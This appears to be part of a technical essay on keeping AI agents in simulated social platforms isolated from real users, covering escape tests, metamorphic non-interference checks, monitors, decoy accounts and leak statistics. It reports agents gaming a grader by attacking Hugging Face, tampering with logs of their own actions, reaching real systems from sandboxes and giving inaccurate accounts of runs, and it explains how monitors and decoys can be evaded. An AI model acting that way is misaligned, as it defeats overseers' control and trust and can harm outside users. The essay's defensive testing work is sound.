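OpenAI's agents tried to work out how ExploitGym would grade them. Many had already found the right answer by cheating, but after reading a paper about the benchmark, they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get around that check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include.

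The same belief led agents to tamper with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in doing this, and they found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not people, but engineers should be wary of relying on an agent's own account of a run.

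These observations come from transcripts, not controlled experiments, so they don't show how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. AISI could not determine when its agents understood that they were affecting real people. Anthropic has started rerunning its models with small changes to the environment, which should give a better answer.

How much it matters if an agent suspects a test depends on what the simulation is testing, as does the need for end-user realism. If agents only check whether messaging works, engineers may as well tell them they are in a test. In scam simulations, though, an agent playing the target may refuse every approach if it suspects a test, which would make any countermeasure look effective.

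For those simulations, engineers can write a limit that doesn't mention a test, such as "You may write only to members of this group", which a real community might have as a rule. A capable agent may still work out from its surroundings that it is in a test, so engineers should compare its behaviour with that of real users before trusting the results, as SimGym did for its shoppers.

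## Checking that isolation holds

Claude was reaching real systems from supposedly offline test machines months before Anthropic found out in July 2026. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every internet path before the runs, or monitoring during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

On 31 August Anthropic published a set of such checks. It had adopted them itself and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the same. It admitted that until then it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic wrote the checks for sealed practice networks. A company that runs a WES has to adapt them because its agents need to connect to the platform that real people use.

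### Before a run

Under Anthropic's practices, a cyber evaluation has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the environment, where an agent can't get them. Testers should verify this before every evaluation.

In a WES, engineers can test the other ways out with a short program on the agents' machine that tries to open an outside website and to email an address the company owns at an outside provider. Both attempts should fail. The engineers also need to run the program on a machine with outside access, where both attempts should succeed. Otherwise, a bug in the program could make every path look closed.

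Emails that the platform sends on an agent's behalf need a separate test. A test account can invite the same outside address to join twice, once with the test mark on the request and once with the mark removed. If the unmarked invitation arrives, these emails will also reach outside addresses whenever a service drops the mark.

#### Trying forbidden actions

The most direct way to test the boundary is to try to cross it. An engineer can have a test account send a friend request to a colleague who has agreed to take part, so that if isolation fails, the request reaches only a volunteer.

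If the platform refuses a test request, the engineer has tested only the check that refused it. In the earlier example of a friend request to Ann, five checks could have blocked it, and the later ones may be broken without anyone noticing. The engineer therefore has to repeat the attempt while bypassing the earlier checks. For example, calling the production code directly with the agent's credentials skips the mechanism layer and tests the privacy rules. To test the credentials alone, the engineer would have to switch off the privacy rules, which is safe only in a copy of the platform.

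For capable agents, Anthropic recommends having the model under test look for weaknesses in its own isolation. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic suggests testing at length, since an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs.

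For a WES, the second sandbox could be a full copy of the platform with invented users in place of real ones. An agent that escaped would reach no real users. But no copy matches the live platform exactly, so the engineers would still need the volunteers.

Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to an external compromise. This suggests that such tests are likely to find ordinary set-up mistakes. These probably deserve at least as much attention as escapes, although OpenAI's agents showed that escapes happen too.

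#### Confirming that the task can be solved

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution. In a WES, a script can check this by completing the task just before the agents start. For a shopping simulation, it would log in, find a speaker for less than $40 and reach the purchase page. This also shows whether the accounts and products the agents need still exist. In a long simulation, the script should run again at intervals, since another engineer's change could make the task impossible halfway through.

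### Testing without a known right answer

The platform should refuse a forbidden friend request, but most events in a simulation have no known correct outcome. Tuli and colleagues point out that if engineers could accurately predict the real behaviour, they wouldn't need a simulation. Engineers can compare a new version of the platform with the previous one, but that doesn't help when the change adds a feature or is meant to correct a fault.

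Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking how the results of several runs relate to one another. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) traces the method to Tsong Yueh Chen, who proposed it in the late 1990s. *PSALM* (2025) explains it using the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still tell that a program is wrong if it gives different answers for 37° and 143°, because the two sines are equal.

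*Gimitest* (2026) states the general form:

$$r_i(x, y) \implies r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

Here $P$ is the program and $x$ and $y$ are two inputs. If the inputs satisfy the relation $r_i$, the outputs must satisfy the relation $r_o$. In the sine example, $r_i$ is that the two angles add up to 180°, and $r_o$ is that the outputs are equal.

#### MIA

The Metamorphic Interaction Automaton (MIA), Facebook's test suite for WW, uses metamorphic testing. A relation for a messaging simulation might be that adding agents who send messages should not reduce the total number of messages.

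In 2021 Ahlgren and colleagues reported that a useful subset of the suite's more than 40 tests gave results within 20 minutes, fast enough for MIA to comment automatically on relevant code changes during review. They called this the first reported use of metamorphic testing in an industrial system that tests code changes continuously. By 2022 MIA was also running the tests that Tuli and colleagues derived from production logs.

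Twenty minutes is fast for a simulation on this scale, but about 200 other changes would have entered Facebook's code in that time, at the rate of more than 100,000 a week that the company gave in 2020. Two changes that pass isolation tests separately may break isolation when combined, so engineers need to repeat the tests on the live platform as well as on each proposed change.

#### Non-interference as a metamorphic relation

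Non-interference, the requirement that agents make no difference to what real users see, fits this form exactly. In the notation used earlier, the relation is:

$$y = \mathrm{purge}_B(x) \implies \mathrm{out}(\mathrm{run}(x), r) = \mathrm{out}(\mathrm{run}(y), r) \quad \text{for every } r \in R$$

The first input, $x$, is a history that includes the agents' actions, and $y$ is the same history without them. The test checks only that Ann's news feed is the same in both runs, so nobody has to know what the feed ought to contain.

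This construction combines Goguen and Meseguer's definition with metamorphic testing, and is not a description of MIA's tests. *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) already proposed metamorphic testing for the security of web systems, where it is also hard to tell correct behaviour from incorrect.

The real platform can't live through the same day twice, so an exact test needs copies. It could work like this:

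1. Engineers make two copies of the platform from the same snapshot of invented data.
2. In both copies, scripted accounts without a test mark play the real users. They perform the same actions at the same times.
3. In one copy, test agents run as well.
4. The engineers compare everything that the scripted users received, including notifications, emails and view counts.

They can then repeat the test with more agents, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The scripted users' results should stay the same each time. Larger runs are more likely to expose effects that depend on load.

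This test would be flaky, as many of MIA's online tests were. Two runs may rank Ann's feed differently even without any agents, because some services use randomness. Engineers can first measure this ordinary variation by comparing two copies without agents. Friend requests and messages should match exactly, while feeds need a statistical comparison. MIA's offline mode removed the flakiness, but Facebook has described the choice between online and offline simulation as a trade-off involving realism, and isolation that holds offline may not hold on the live platform.

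The comparison also misses any leak present in both copies. If the snapshot already contains the test accounts and one of them appears in a scripted user's search, it appears in both runs.

On the live platform, engineers can switch the simulation on and off at randomly chosen hours for a few weeks. If real users' pages load more slowly while it is on, the agents are probably the cause, and the difference is an estimate of the delay they add. Because the hours are random, a busy evening is as likely to fall when the simulation is on as when it is off.

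### During a run

Anthropic's practices call for continuously monitoring the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The monitor can be another AI model or a set of fixed rules, but it has to be given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

In its own evaluations, Anthropic has used a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment, and for unexpected internet access, and blocks the action before it takes effect. Blocking matters on a social platform because a monitor that reads the log afterwards can detect a test agent's message only after a real user has received it. According to Ahlgren and colleagues, the monitor in WW's 2020 design recorded events for later analysis.

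For a WES, the scope can be a list of permitted accounts and actions, with a limit on how many actions each agent may take. The monitor should have its own copy of the list, so that a mistake in one copy can't affect both the monitor and the mechanism layer.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose the agents send 100,000 messages a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. An engineer would see 100 false alarms a day and might start to dismiss every alert. Human reviewers of Anthropic's training environments similarly dismissed some correct warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use for too long.

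Engineers can have a rule with almost no false alarms, such as "the recipient is not on the list", stop the run immediately without review. An AI monitor that reads the agents' reasoning can flag vaguer signs to a person.

Monitoring network traffic separately is useful because it doesn't depend on understanding the agents. UK AISI discovered its July incident this way.

If agents learn during the simulation, an agent that loses its reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the forbidden action. Anthropic changed its classifier for training runs to avoid this, though it hasn't explained how. One option is to exclude from the training data any run that the monitor stops, so that the agent learns nothing from it.

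#### Decoy accounts

A decoy account is one that no agent has a legitimate reason to reach. It has no test mark and is outside the synthetic population, so the platform treats it as a real user's account. If a test account messages it or even opens its profile, engineers can be sure that the isolation has failed.

Decoys are useful because they can reveal isolation failures that nobody anticipated. A search bug, a guessed account number and a group invitation would all show up as contact with a decoy.

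Decoys have to be where an escaping agent is likely to look, so those meant for the scammer should resemble ideal victims. Placing them at random would be almost useless. If an escaped agent picked its targets at random from 2 billion users, 1,000 decoys would catch one contact in 2 million. Suppose instead that the scammer's search exposes 50 accounts, five of which are decoys, and it contacts ten of the 50 at random. The chance that it contacts at least one decoy is about 69%. By then it has probably contacted several real people too, so decoys can limit a leak but can't prevent it.

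Real users may find an invented decoy account and try to befriend someone who doesn't exist. Engineers could hide the account from real users, but the same rule might also hide it from the agents, and then the alarm would never go off. Using the real accounts of employees who volunteer avoids this problem. Real people will contact those accounts too, so the alarm should go off only when the sender is on the list of test accounts.

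The same idea works for credentials. The PocketOS agent found a powerful key in an unrelated file. In files like that, engineers can leave a key that grants no access and raises an alarm when someone tries to use it.

A capable agent may recognise a decoy and avoid it, especially if it can read code or documents that mention the decoy. The list of decoys therefore belongs where the agents can't access it.

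### After a run

#### Comparing the two sides

After a run, engineers can compare what the agents did with what users received. Suppose the mechanism layer's log shows that the agents sent 10,000 friend requests. The platform's records show that 9,950 reached test accounts, and the refusal logs list another 46. The remaining four may have failed for a harmless reason or gone to real people, so an engineer has to trace each one.

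The company must also check everything that real users received during the run. Any item whose sender is on the list of test accounts is a leak. This check catches requests that bypassed the mechanism layer and so never appeared in its log. The company can check email the same way, using the mail provider's delivery records.

An agent's transcript can't replace the receiving side's records. Mythos 5 thought the scanners that installed its malicious package were part of the exercise, so a reader who relied on its account would not have learned that real companies had run the code.

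A prompt comparison could have helped Anthropic find the three incidents much sooner. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after its evaluations. It began a full review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and found the incidents the next day. Evidence of the earliest incident had been available since April.

That review missed the fourth incident, so a company needs a complete list of its runs before it can reconcile them. A later, wider scan covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic reports that this scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

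#### Deleting what remains

WW's published run loop ends with a clean-up. Engineers should compare the records first, because the clean-up may delete the evidence of a leak.

Engineers also need to check that the clean-up worked. One way is to put a random word, different for each run, into every post and message that the agents write. After the clean-up, an engineer searches for the word from an ordinary account, and then in caches, exported tables and the training data for recommendation systems. Any match is data that the clean-up missed. This search doesn't find traces without text, such as follows and views, but engineers can find those by searching for the agents' account numbers.

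#### Telling the people affected

If a leak has reached someone, deleting what the agent sent may not be enough. Ann may already have seen the friend request, and if it vanishes she can't tell whether a stranger had been looking at her profile. The company should tell her what she received and what the agent was able to read.

The company can't wait for complaints before it investigates, because the people affected may not notice a leak. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after it identified the incidents, and those it reached had not noticed them.

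### What clean runs can prove

Suppose a company has run its simulation $n$ times and found no leak. If each run has the same chance $p$ of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest leak rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in 333 leaks. If it runs 200 simulations a day, that rate still allows a leak about every other day.

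If leaks occur in about one run in 23,500, as in Anthropic's July count, a pilot of 1,000 runs has only about a 4% chance of including one. A 95% chance of including at least one would take about 70,000 runs.

#### Why the runs are not independent

These calculations are too optimistic because they treat each run as independent, while most leaks come from faults that many runs share. Four of Anthropic's six affected runs involved the same evaluation and the same real company, so the six runs amount to three separate incidents. The fault also affected more than one company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that one incident involved several of its customers.

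Suppose a company gets 1,000 clean runs from ten environments, 100 in each, and each environment leaks either in every run or in none. The company then has only ten independent observations, and up to about 26% of the environments it builds the same way could still leak.

An environment can also be open without a leak occurring. An agent that finds the flag inside the practice network has no reason to look for the internet, so its clean run provides almost no evidence that the isolation holds.

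Inspecting the configuration is much more informative. Let $c$ be the chance that a new environment has an open connection, and $q$ the chance that a run in an open environment leaks. After $n$ clean runs in that environment, the chance that it is open is:

$$P(\text{open} \mid n \text{ clean runs}) = \frac{c(1-q)^n}{1 - c + c(1-q)^n}$$

If $c$ is 10% and $q$ is one in 23,500, then 1,000 clean runs reduce the chance that the environment is open from 10% to 9.6%. An engineer could instead use the short program described above to try the connection. If the program detects an open connection 99% of the time and reports that this one is closed, the chance that the environment is open falls from 10% to about 0.1%. It would take about 108,000 clean runs to lower it as much.

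Inspection only covers the paths that someone thought to inspect, and it can't find flaws that nobody knows about, such as the ones OpenAI's agents used. Planting decoys, attempting escapes and comparing records can reveal those flaws. Counting clean runs is most useful for faults that none of the other checks would catch.

Test results also apply only to the version of the code that was tested. Even a thousand clean runs from last week may be out of date, because a platform like Facebook's may have had tens of thousands of code changes since then.

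### The public evidence on WW

Facebook promised more about reliability in its 2020 announcement than the engineers did in their paper, where they aimed only to "reduce the risk". The two sources are closer on contact with users, as Facebook stated that bots "cannot engage with real users" and Ahlgren and colleagues describe their fully isolated bots as isolated "by construction".

Neither document gives a leak rate or mentions an outside audit, and no such figure or audit appears to have been made public since. In 2024, Alshahwan and colleagues still described WW's test users as "completely isolated from real users" but gave no measurement to support the claim.

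Counting clean runs can't establish that a leak is impossible. Even a million independent clean runs would be consistent with a leak in one run in 333,000. To justify the word "cannot", Meta would have to show that its design leaves no path from a test account to a real one, and that it keeps checking this as the code changes. MIA and the proposed privacy-breaking bots are evidence that Facebook's engineers took testing seriously. But MIA's published description concerns the reliability of simulation tests, and an agent's failure to open another test account's photographs tests only the privacy rules, not everything that separates test accounts from real ones.

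No leak from WW seems to have become public either, but this is weak evidence, since a stray friend request looks like ordinary spam to the person who gets it.

Anthropic arranged METR's investigation only after its own isolation had failed. Without waiting for a failure, Meta could let an outside evaluator try to reach volunteers' accounts from inside WW, and publish how many attempts each barrier stopped. This would reveal little about Meta's defences against scammers, which it has good reason to keep secret.
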